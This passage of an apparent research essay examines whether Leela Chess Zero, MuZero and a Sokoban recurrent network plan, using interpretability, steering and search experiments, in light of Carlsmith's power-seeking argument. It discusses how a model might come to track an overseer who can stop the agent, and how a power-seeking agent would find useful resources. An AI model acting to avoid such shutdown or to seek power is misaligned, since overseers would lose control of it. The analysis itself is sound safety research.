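Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move was the top choice at some middle layer but not in the final output. Using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those need only two moves by the player. In 97.0% of them, the network's value output is higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move it plays.

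With so many layers making different choices, some might find the right move by luck. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching and ablation gave the same pattern as before, with somewhat smaller effects, and probes found the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step. The only step left in the body of the network processes each square separately, so the network often drops the correct move there, after it has finished moving information between squares.

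The correct line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, while the network plays a quiet move in 68.3%. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. They measured how strongly each layer favoured moves that changed features such as king safety and threats, and found that late layers shifted towards safety.

They then steered the network against this preference. From positions in ordinary games, they calculated v, the direction in the activations that most increases the network's preference for moves that reduce the opponent's threats. They added a multiple of v to the activations h on every square:

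h′ = h + α × (average size of h) × v

With a strength of α = −0.5 at the second-to-last layer, the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats and solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The researchers had chosen the layer and strength on a separate set of puzzles, and they excluded the 53 puzzles that appeared in both sets.

This shows that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but the figure probably overstates how often steering uncovers an existing solution. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so a more aggressive network should do better on them even without a solution to uncover. On the separate set, steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Across that set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, but no longer solved 129 others. In support of their interpretation, Sandmann and colleagues found that steering in random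 directions helped much less. When they steered at an early layer instead, about three-quarters of the improvement on recovered puzzles still arose in the final layer.

The final layer overrides some correct solutions, but it also supplies much of the network's strength, so the network would solve fewer puzzles overall without it. Reading the move from the layer before it would recover 43.7% of the forgotten puzzles, or about 3,800, but lose 23.3% of the solved ones, or about 5,500.

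Search corrects most of the errors. Sandmann and colleagues restored the same network's tree search and counted how often it found the first move of a forgotten puzzle.

| Positions searched | Forgotten puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 (the network alone) | 0% |
| 8 | 53.7% |
| 128 | 92.0% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% |

They also ran the search that had produced Leela's training data, and it gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. If these positions had come up, training would therefore have pushed Leela toward the correct move. More likely, safe moves are usually best in the positions Leela did train on, and its preference for them carried over to rare positions where they are not.

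An intervention can show that a network uses look-ahead without showing that look-ahead determines its move. In one forgotten puzzle, cutting the look-ahead connection reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so look-ahead was affecting the output, but the network still played a different move. To predict behaviour from an internal algorithm, a researcher also needs to know what competes with it and which has more influence on the output. A wrong move also doesn't show that the network failed to find the right one. Sandmann and colleagues saw forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but ran the causal tests on only one, so they can't say how common this cause is.

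### When the game changes

In ordinary games, a searching engine and a network trained on its answers may choose the same moves, so situations where they might choose different moves are a better test of the close-enough standard.

Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network on Fischer random chess, which has the same board, pieces and goal as ordinary chess but shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. The network had a rating of 2,054 against programs in ordinary chess and only 1,539 in Fischer random. Some of its skill carried over, but much of it depended on familiar arrangements. The comparison is rough, because Lichess rates the two games separately and the researchers did not test a searching engine the same way. An engine that evaluates positions with a network might also have lost strength.

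The difference between the two designs is clearer when the goal changes. Some tournaments settle ties with a game in which a draw counts as a win for Black. In a hypothetical game of this kind, White can trade queens (move A) or sacrifice a piece for an attack (move B). A win is worth 1 and a loss −1.

| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value if a draw is worth 0 | Value if a draw is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
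| A | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| B | 45% | 10% | 45% | 0.00 | −0.10 |

Move A is better under the usual scoring, but move B is better under the tie-break scoring. Leela's value output gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, so an engineer can adapt the full engine to the tie-break scoring by changing the value of a draw from 0 to −1. Suppose the policy output still reflects the usual scoring and gives A a prior of 0.95 and B a prior of 0.05. If the search uses AlphaZero's selection formula with c = 1.25 and the values in the table, B still receives about 78 of the first 100 visits, so the engine plays B.

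The policy network on its own keeps playing A, because its input does not include the new scoring and it was trained on searches that used the old scoring. Like the model-free agent that keeps turning into a blocked corridor, it needs new training before its choice changes.

The searching engine adapts imperfectly too. Its estimates are based on games in which Black plays for a win, but Black would now be happy with a draw. AlphaZero would be harder to adapt than Leela because its value output is a single number, and a value of 0.20 could mean either 20% wins and 80% draws or 60% wins and 40% losses. Search makes it easier to change an agent's goal only if the agent predicts outcomes separately from scoring them.

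Failing this test doesn't disqualify the network under Carlsmith's definition, which requires neither an explicit objective nor the ability to adopt a new one. A network could plan very well for the single goal that training gave it. A test that keeps the goal fixed and changes the situation is more relevant to his argument, because an agent that seeks power has to find new means to an end it already has. The small network did poorly at Fischer random chess, which is a mild test of this kind.

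### What the networks predict, and what they leave out

Leela's policy network predicts consequences, at least in difficult tactical positions. The evidence is strong that it predicts the player's next move, weaker for later moves, and suggestive that it compares two lines of play. The transformers of Ruoss and colleagues predict consequences in a more limited sense, because they estimate how likely each move is to win. No one has shown whether they do so by looking ahead.

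Both kinds of network choose moves partly by these predictions. The program around the transformers plays the move with the highest estimate. In Leela, the predicted line changes the probability of the first move, but a bias toward safe play can outweigh it. Treating Leela's network as a planner therefore predicts its moves well in most positions but poorly where the winning move looks dangerous. The network meets the close-enough standard for ordinary chess, though less securely than AlphaZero, whose search can correct its network's initial evaluation. Without search, the network uses the same amount of computation on every position, however hard, so it can't use extra time to improve its choice.

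These networks' models of the world cover less than AlphaZero's does. None covers anything beyond the board, and the transformers' models also leave out the history of the game. The networks have no strategic awareness because they receive no input about the computers they run on or the people who operate them.

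## MuZero: planning in a learned model

AlphaZero searches with the exact rules of its game, but few situations outside board games come with a perfect simulator. MuZero, AlphaZero's successor at DeepMind, learns a simulator from experience and searches inside it. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) applies this design to three board games and 57 Atari 2600 video games.

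Carlsmith counts MuZero as a planner, and its code does contain a tree search. But the quality of that search depends on MuZero's predictions, which researchers have since found are often poor.

### Three learned functions

MuZero has three parts, all neural networks:

1. The representation function h turns the observations so far into a hidden state s₀, which is a list of numbers.
2. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
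3. The prediction function f takes a hidden state and gives a probability for each action and an estimate of the value, as AlphaZero's network does for a real position.

In symbols, where k counts the imagined steps:

s₀ = h(observations)

rₖ, sₖ = g(sₖ₋₁, aₖ)

pₖ, vₖ = f(sₖ)

MuZero uses AlphaZero's search with two changes. When the search adds a new branch, it applies g instead of the rules of the game, so everything below the root of the tree is a hidden state rather than a simulated board or screen. It also counts rewards along the path, since Atari games award points during play. Suppose a path of two actions has predicted rewards of 0 and 1 and ends in a hidden state with a value of 5. With γ = 0.997, the search credits the first action with 0 + 0.997 × 1 + 0.997² × 5 ≈ 5.97. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

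For training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the first observation with h, and feeds the actions it really took into g, five times in a row. It then compares its predictions with what happened:

loss = Σ [reward error + value error + policy error] + a small penalty on large weights

The sum runs over the starting point and the five imagined steps. The reward error compares rₖ with the reward that MuZero received at that step. The policy error compares pₖ with the share of visits that the search gave each action when play reached that step. For the value error, the target in board games is the final result. In Atari, where games are long, the target combines the next n real rewards with the search's own estimate ν of everything after them:

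z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿνₙ

MuZero's loss does not require a hidden state to resemble the board or the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues left this requirement out deliberately, so that the network could use its capacity for whatever helps it predict rewards, values and good moves.

MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% on a scale where human testers score 100%. The best earlier agent, R2D2, which was model-free, had a median of 1,921%, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games.

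### Value equivalence

A robot stands in a corridor, three steps from a charger. Reaching the charger earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The robot's camera also shows a screen that displays one of 1,000 pictures at random, and a desk where a technician may be sitting. If the robot always walks forward, the value is 0.81 at three steps from the charger, 0.9 at two and 1 at one.

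A complete model of this scene would need 3 × 1,000 × 2 = 6,000 states. A model that keeps only the distance needs only three states, and it predicts every reward and every value correctly. Its predictions would be just as accurate if it contained a technician who vanished after every step, because the technician has no effect on the reward.

This property is value equivalence. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, define it relative to a set of policies Π. A model m is properly value equivalent if, for every policy π in Π and every state s,

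value of π at s according to m = true value of π at s

They prove that if some features of a state never affect these values, a model can give those features any behaviour. They also show that, under mild assumptions, reducing a loss like MuZero's lowers an upper bound on how far a model departs from value equivalence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a model as a misspecification suited to its task, since it gets the values right even if it gets the observations wrong. The original MuZero predicts a single next state for each action. The survey also covers a later extension to games of chance, which adds a learned node for the random event between the agent's action and the next state.

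How well an agent can plan with the model depends on the choice of Π. Suppose a door behind the robot leads to a charger worth 10, and the robot has only ever walked forward. A model that values the door at 0 is still value equivalent for the policy "walk forward", but a robot planning with it will miss the better charger. Grimm and colleagues prove that the best plan in the model is also the best plan in reality if the model is right about every deterministic policy. The guarantee can fail if Π leaves out even a single policy, when that policy is the only optimal one.

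Value equivalence also determines when a model would have to track something like power. Suppose the technician, when present, stops half of all runs as the robot reaches the two-step mark. The value at three steps then falls from 0.81 to 0.405 whenever someone is at the desk, so a value-equivalent model has to track whether the desk is occupied. It could do this with one number that halves the value, without representing a person, a switch or a reason for using it.

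### How accurate is the model?

MuZero is trained to achieve value equivalence. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how closely it does so. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout (bouncing a ball to knock out bricks). They compared the total reward the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the total the real environment gave.

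The predictions were close to perfect over one or two steps, but the error grew with each further step, up to the training limit of ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. This was the easiest test, because the actions came from the same policy that had produced the training data.

Next, He and colleagues ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two environments, by how likely the agent was to choose it. The model's error was larger for less likely sequences. They also used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy at other stages. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models were very inaccurate when evaluating later policies. An agent with such a model can't plan its way to the better policy it will eventually learn, because the model's evaluations don't show that the policy is better.

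To see how much the model contributes to search, they replaced the value network's estimates with estimates from random play inside the model. They ran this search once guided by MuZero's policy, as usual, and once with the same prior for every action.

| Environment | Search without the policy's guidance | Search with the policy's guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent, but far worse than with the true simulator | Better than the policy alone |
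| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the policy alone |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the policy alone |

The policy's guidance mainly saves time in AlphaZero, but in MuZero it also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. Jinke He and colleagues suspect that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a richer way to represent values and policies, and that MuZero's ability to discover better behaviour through search is limited.

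That conclusion may be too pessimistic about MuZero as people normally run it. Throughout training, the same agents scored substantially higher when they searched with the value network than when they sampled from the policy. The three environments also exclude board games, where MuZero's model seems to be much better.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, gave MuZero a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In Go on a 9×9 board and in Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the decoded boards were accurate a few moves ahead and blurry after 20, but the predicted course of the game still followed the real one. In three Atari games, the pictures stayed accurate for about five steps, the length used in training, and small moving objects such as balls and ghosts often blurred or disappeared. Guei and colleagues conclude that search can compensate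 for many of these errors, although very large search trees make play worse.

These results probably overstate how much visual detail the standard MuZero's hidden states keep, because the decoder was trained together with the model, which encourages the hidden states to keep that detail. The standard loss has no term that does this, and none that makes the hidden state g predicts for a later step match the one h produces at that step. According to *UniZero* (2024), visualisations of trained agents suggest that the two can diverge and make planning unstable.

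### Does search help more in training or during play?

MuZero uses search to compute training targets for its policy, to choose the actions that generate training data, and to choose actions after training. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested these uses separately in eight tasks, including two Atari games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, simulated robots and 9×9 Go. On their scale, a random network scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

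| Where the agent uses full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looks one step ahead to compute targets) | 46.7% |
| Policy targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions in training only | 66.7% |
| Both, but not during play | 90.3% |
| Both, and during play | 100% |

Roughly four-fifths of the improvement over the one-step agent came from search during training. By the end of training, the policy network had learned most of what search could add, so MuZero is another case of amortized planning. Search during play was crucial in only two of the eight tasks, Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent has to swing a two-link pendulum upright. Agents that searched only two steps ahead during training often still learned reasonable policies, even in Sokoban and Go.

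Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar difference between Go and Atari when they varied the search time of trained agents. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its time per move rose from about 0.1 seconds, as in training, to 10 seconds, and it matched AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator, throughout that range. In Atari, the improvement was slight and stopped at around 100 simulations. MuZero therefore clearly passes the test of extra computing time in Go, but only barely passes it in Atari.

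A bad model is only part of the explanation. When Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents search with the exact simulator, the median score rose by only about two percentage points, although the score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled. They then replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn without regard to the policy, and performance collapsed even with the exact simulator. The value function had learned about situations that the agent's own behaviour leads to, and was unreliable in others. KataGo, whose simulator is also exact, made the same kind of error when it misjudged the ring of stones.

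### New levels and new tasks

If MuZero has learned how a game works, it should cope with levels it has never played. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pacman game and tested them on new ones. Search in the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores fell sharply beyond that. Search with the exact simulator helped more, but the agents still scored far below what they would have achieved by training directly on the new mazes. The researchers conclude that planning can't make up for a policy and value function that don't carry over to new situations.

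Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, reached a more favourable result with more varied training. They used Procgen, a set of 16 games whose levels a program generates at random, and trained on 500 levels of each. On a scale from the lowest possible score (0) to the highest (1), the agents did as follows on unseen levels:

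| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Model-free copy of MuZero | 0.36 |
| The same, but it also learns a model and never plans with it | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also trained to reconstruct the screen | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also trained to predict its own later hidden states | 0.64 |

About two-thirds of MuZero's advantage over the model-free copy appears as soon as the agent learns a model, before it does any planning. This fits He and colleagues' suspicion that the model helps partly by improving what the network represents. The two extra kinds of training add even more, which counts against the idea that a model needs to capture only what matters for reward. Anand and colleagues decoded the hidden states of a standard MuZero without letting the decoder affect training. In the game Chaser, the hidden state for the current step encoded the position of the player's character,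 but the state for five steps ahead encoded it less precisely. A perfect value-equivalent model would keep that position, since the score depends on it. Training on rewards alone does not seem to teach a network everything that affects them.

New goals were harder for MuZero than new levels. Meta-World is a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as pushing or picking up an object. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks and 26.5% of attempts at new ones, compared with 85.2% and 6.8% for the model-free copy. Anand and colleagues suggest that a model shaped by the rewards of its training tasks may represent too little beyond what matters for those rewards. An engineer can rescore Leela Chess Zero's win, draw and loss probabilities for a new goal, but can't simply do the same with MuZero's predictions, because they consist of the old rewards and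 values. Anand and colleagues also point out that an agent facing a new task has to discover what earns reward there, so the model may not be the main obstacle.

### Accurate models and successful agents

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) show in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* that an agent can succeed at a task with an inaccurate model or fail with an accurate one. They tested three recent systems on simple physical tasks, such as swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart. They compared the hidden state each model predicted after a number of steps with the one it formed from the actual observation at that point. A score of 100% means perfect agreement.

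In one version of that task, the systems received a single camera frame and the true starting velocities. TD-MPC2, which learns from rewards and values much as MuZero does, earned a reward of 865, although its predictions 30 steps ahead scored 5.0%. LeWM, which learns only to predict, without rewards, scored 94.4% for its predictions but earned a reward of 195. TD-MPC2's policy and value networks may compensate for its poor model. LeWM has neither network, and its accuracy over 30 steps did not help with a manoeuvre that takes longer. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider did not test MuZero. They present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, and do not claim that all such models fail.

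Models like LeWM can serve many goals because they are trained without a specified goal, but a planner using one still needs a way to score the outcomes it predicts. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, prove that which of two goals is closer, measured by distance between hidden states, can differ between two equally exact models. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal about 100 steps away in a world of two rooms joined by a doorway. A standard planner that samples thousands of action sequences succeeded 13.3% of the time when it scored outcomes by distance between LeWM's hidden states, and 73.0% when it used a learned value function. With a second world model, the value function made no such difference.

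They also trained a network to improve plans step by step, and it reached 99.3% with LeWM while simulating 9 action sequences per decision instead of 9,000. The company-led team was evaluating its own method. If the result holds up, planning in a separately trained model is coming to require much less computation, and such a model can keep some information that is irrelevant to a particular reward. The models in these experiments were still narrow, with a separate one for each environment.

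### What the model leaves out

Like AlphaZero, MuZero receives only the state of a game, so its model contains nothing about its own weights, processors or training, or about the people who run it.

Computing power affects MuZero's rewards in Go. Every training game used 800 simulations per move, so the value function learned how games end when MuZero searches that much. Its estimates therefore include the benefit of that computing power, but the amount isn't represented anywhere, because it never varied and no action could change it. MuZero's predictions also leave out the effects of training, since each update to the weights changes how it will play its next game and the predictions stop at the end of the current one.

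The standard description of reinforcement learning makes the same omission. It separates the agent from the environment with a boundary that only actions, observations and rewards cross, so nothing in the environment can directly alter the agent. Even AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner that considers every computable environment, makes this assumption. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and body, because it treats its own policy as safe from being overwritten by events in the environment. A very broad model can therefore still leave out the agent.

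Real agents run on computers that are part of the world, a situation Demski and Garrabrant named in *Embedded Agency* (2019). As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains their idea, an embedded agent models itself as part of its environment, which allows it to anticipate what others might believe about it. The 2025 paper develops this into a mathematical theory in which the agent predicts its own actions together with its observations, and each possible world contains the agent and the way it learns. The agent's beliefs about itself then affect its other beliefs. For example, if it knows that an opponent runs the same program, its own likely move is evidence about the opponent's.

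It is not yet clear how well such agents would work. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures* examines the most direct way to embed AIXI, letting it predict its actions by the same rules as its observations, and reports that useful guarantees about the predicted actions are hard to find. Both works are theoretical, and neither describes a trained system like MuZero.

MuZero has one small piece of a self-model. The policy term in its loss trains it to predict which actions its own search will favour several steps later, and it uses those predictions to guide its current search. But it predicts only the choices and does not represent the search process that produces them.

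### Does MuZero still count as a planner?

MuZero predicts the consequences of its actions as rewards, values and its own later choices. These predictions are good for a few steps along familiar paths, better in board games than in Atari, and poor for actions it rarely takes. It uses them to choose moves, since the visit counts from its search determine each one, though in many games its policy network alone would do nearly as well. Its model covers one game at a time, leaves out much of that game, and includes neither MuZero itself nor anyone who could stop it.

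Like KataGo's misjudgements, these errors don't disqualify MuZero as a planner. In Go, the conclusion that MuZero plans is about as secure as it is for AlphaZero, because MuZero's search gains as much from extra time as a search with the exact rules. In Atari, MuZero's code does choose actions by simulating the future, but knowing this helps little in predicting what it will do. Whether MuZero meets the close-enough standard there depends mostly on the planning that training has already built into its policy.

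The unreliable model matters more for the kind of planning Carlsmith's argument requires. An agent that seeks power has to recognise the worth of actions unlike those it usually takes, and one of his 2025 conditions is that its search includes such options. MuZero's search rarely tries actions to which its policy assigns low probability, and when He and colleagues forced it to, the model gave inaccurate predictions. A MuZero-like agent could learn that a resource is useful if the resource affected its rewards in training, as the technician's presence would affect the robot's. On this evidence, it would be unlikely to discover a resource's usefulness for the first time by search alone.

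## A Sokoban network that learned to plan by itself

MuZero plans with a model it learned and a search procedure its engineers wrote. A network trained to play the puzzle game Sokoban was given neither a model nor a search procedure. It learned from rewards alone, by model-free reinforcement learning, yet researchers have since read plans from its activations, changed those plans, and traced much of the procedure that builds them. Leela's chess network also seems to look ahead, but it learned from the results of searches.

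### The puzzle and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid with walls and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. A push that brings one box closer to a target may also block the only route for another. The levels used in this research have four boxes and four targets on an 8×8 area.

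In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) asked whether a network could learn to plan in Sokoban without a world model. Earlier researchers had built networks that mirrored the structure of a planning algorithm, such as a search tree, but Guez and colleagues used only standard components. Their network, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), is recurrent, meaning it carries activations from one step to the next as a memory. In each layer, these activations form a grid that matches the board, with a list of numbers for every square. A layer updates each square's numbers mainly using the numbers for that square and its immediate neighbours.

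The most studied version has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each move, with each run called a tick. The network earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The network is not trained to predict the next position.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of levels it had never seen. An agent built to simulate future moves solved 84%, and one built around a search tree solved 57%. The DRC was trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. Guez and colleagues argued that planning should be judged by behaviour, and that a planner should handle new situations, learn from relatively little data, and make good use of extra time. The DRC plans by those tests, but a large collection of learned rules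 of thumb might pass them too, at least in a single game.

### Gains from extra time

Guez and colleagues tested whether extra computing time helped by making the network wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level. During the wait, it could keep computing, but its actions had no effect. Its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without the grid layout did not improve.

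Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and found that waiting six steps improved its performance by 4.7%. On levels that the network solved only after waiting, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait. The extra time seems to prevent greedy pushes that spoil the rest of the level.

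The trained network also gains time to compute without help. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them beginning within the first five steps. Forcing the network to wait six steps eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with an equally long wait, the network followed the same route it had taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The walking itself therefore seems to matter little. Most of the cycles look like a way to keep computing before a push that can't be undone, though a small fraction may be accidental.

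### Reading the plan

Improvement with time doesn't show what the network is computing. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC they had trained for 250 million steps. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This definition drops the usual requirement for a separate world model, much as Carlsmith's close-enough standard does.

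They guessed that the network would plan square by square, and tested for two concepts:

- Agent approach direction: will the agent step onto this square later, and if so, from which direction will it come next time?
- Box push direction: will the agent push a box off this square later, and if so, which way will the next one go?

Each concept has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. The correct label depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign it only after the episode had ended. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the activations g at a single square:

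score for label k = wₖ · g

Here g is a list of 32 numbers and wₖ is a list of 32 weights. The probe chooses the label with the highest score. With five labels, it has only 160 weights.

The agent never visits most squares again, so a probe that always predicted "never" would often be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score, which penalises both missed and false predictions and gives every label equal weight. Their probes scored far higher than similar probes trained on the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input hardly improved its score, which suggests that the network stores information about each square's future at that square's own position.

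The predicted labels, when drawn on the board as arrows, tend to form connected routes from boxes to targets over several ticks. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to the other side. Over the next few ticks, the arrows moved to a longer route that worked. The researchers also added walls partway through a level, much like the blocked corridor in the maze example, and the plan changed to go around them. These are chosen examples on handmade levels, so they show that the network can revise a plan but not how reliably it does so.

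Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' F1 scores rose over those ticks. This shows that the plan moved closer to what the agent later did, which could happen even if the plan were bad. But the agent also succeeded more often after waiting, so its plans were probably getting better too. In copies saved during the first 50 million steps of training, the network reliably gained from extra time only once the probes could decode both concepts well.

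### Changing the plan

To find out whether the network uses this plan, Bush and colleagues tried to rewrite it. To make the network represent label k at a square, they added the probe's weights for that label to the activations there:

g′ = g + wₖ

The researchers built 200 levels of each of two types, using 25 designs per type in eight rotated or reflected versions. Every level offered a short route and a long one. In the first type, these were routes for the agent to walk to the boxes, and in the second, routes for pushing one box to its target. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added "never" to squares along it, and at one square they added the direction that led onto the long route, without changing the board itself. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random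 weights of a similar size.

| Layer changed | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random | Box's path: trained probe | Box's path: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for the agent's path are strong at every layer. The results for the box's path are weakest in the first layer, where random changes did more than half as well as the trained probe. The random results also varied greatly between sets of random weights. Still, the agent had to finish the whole level by a route it would normally avoid, which is hard to explain if the changes only damaged the network.

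In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran harder experiments, trying to change individual moves on the most difficult standard levels, and got different results. Their box probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the predicted direction of a box changed the agent's action to match in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if any of the three alternative directions counted. Changing the agent's own predicted path worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% if any alternative counted.

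The two sets of results are compatible if the plan consists mainly of box routes, with the agent's walking fitted around them. On the handmade levels, the agent had a long walk before it reached any box, so its walking plan made a difference. On hard levels, the next step usually depends on which box the agent is about to push and where. When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually replaced a bad plan with a better one and followed that.

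### How the network builds a route

Probes show that a plan exists but not where it comes from. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the weights of the network they had trained for the 2024 study. It has 96 channels, 32 in each layer, and each channel is a map of the board with one number per square. The researchers inspected them all and identified 59 path channels, which store future moves and can be read without a probe. For example, if a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the network is set to push a box to the right from there.

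To test whether these channels carry the plan from one moment to the next, the researchers erased the channels' stored contents but left them able to respond to the current board. The success rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 randomly chosen path channels.

The network builds its routes with kernels, which are small grids of weights that determine how each square affects its neighbours. Some kernels start a route beside each box and target. Others extend the routes one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. A third group lets a route turn by passing activity from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. The kernels for going straight are stronger, so a route usually turns only when it can't continue straight.

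In a simplified example, a box stands in column 1 and its target is in column 7 of the same row. The agent has to push the box right from each of columns 1 to 6. The "box right" channel first becomes active at both ends of this route, in columns 1 and 6. One extension adds columns 2 and 5, and the next adds 3 and 4, which completes the route. If the route were extended only forwards from the box, it would take five extensions instead of two.

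The extension kernels contain part of a world model, because they encode where a box ends up after a push in each direction. The network also represents impossible pushes, using negative values at obstacles. When a route runs into a wall, the kernels that extended it carry the negative value back along it. This erases the last few squares, back to a junction where the route can continue in another direction. Programmers call this backtracking, and the network learned it from rewards.

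Taufeeque and colleagues tested the explanation by making the negative values at a wall positive. The network then planned a route through the wall. Across 512 levels, the same change stopped the network from erasing the neighbouring part of a route in 85.1% of cases in channels that store distant moves, but in only 48.9% of cases in channels for the next ten or so steps, where negative values also have other uses.

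One of those uses is choosing between routes. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, so a slight advantage grows until only one direction remains. When the researchers removed the connections between two of these channels, both routes stayed active. The channels for distant moves don't compete in this way, and can hold a plan to push a second box downward through a square while the short-term channels hold a plan to push the first box rightward through the same square.

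### Whether this counts as search

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes, and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not do this. They couldn't find a value for each plan in the activations, and the network's need for extra time didn't match the amount of work a standard search algorithm would do on the same level. Bush and colleagues, by contrast, thought the plans grew much as they would in a search from both ends at once.

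The later work on path channels supplies some of the missing evidence by showing two routes active at the same time and a mechanism that picks one. But the mechanism does not compare the routes by how much reward they would earn. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two partial routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and chose the longer one, although its training had penalised every step. When the longer route started three squares short instead of two, the network chose the shorter one.

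The network therefore tends to choose whichever route connects first. Because routes grow at a limited speed, this is usually the shorter one on ordinary levels, and the result is nearly the same as if the network counted steps. Treating the network as a planner that searches for short solutions predicts its behaviour well on those levels but fails when someone tampers with its memory.

Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, a term for an AI that has learned to pursue goals through internal reasoning. They liken the strength of a path channel to a value function, but acknowledge that it ignores the length of the route. It is debatable whether this amounts to a learned goal, but the answer makes little difference to whether the network plans in Carlsmith's sense.

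### How far the finding extends

The DRC's design suits Sokoban unusually well. Its memory has a place for every square of the board, and its layers pass information between neighbouring squares, just as boxes move from one square to the next. This guides the network much less than a built-in search would, but it may have made this algorithm easy to learn. Taufeeque and colleagues caution that another architecture or game could lead to a different algorithm. But they found path channels and extension kernels in four more DRCs trained from different random starting weights, so the result isn't an accident of one training run.

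Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a ResNet, a common type of network without the DRC's memory, and in a DRC that plays a simplified version of Pacman. But they write that it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Guez and colleagues similarly wrote in 2019 that it remained to be seen whether model-free planning would work in environments as complex as the real world.

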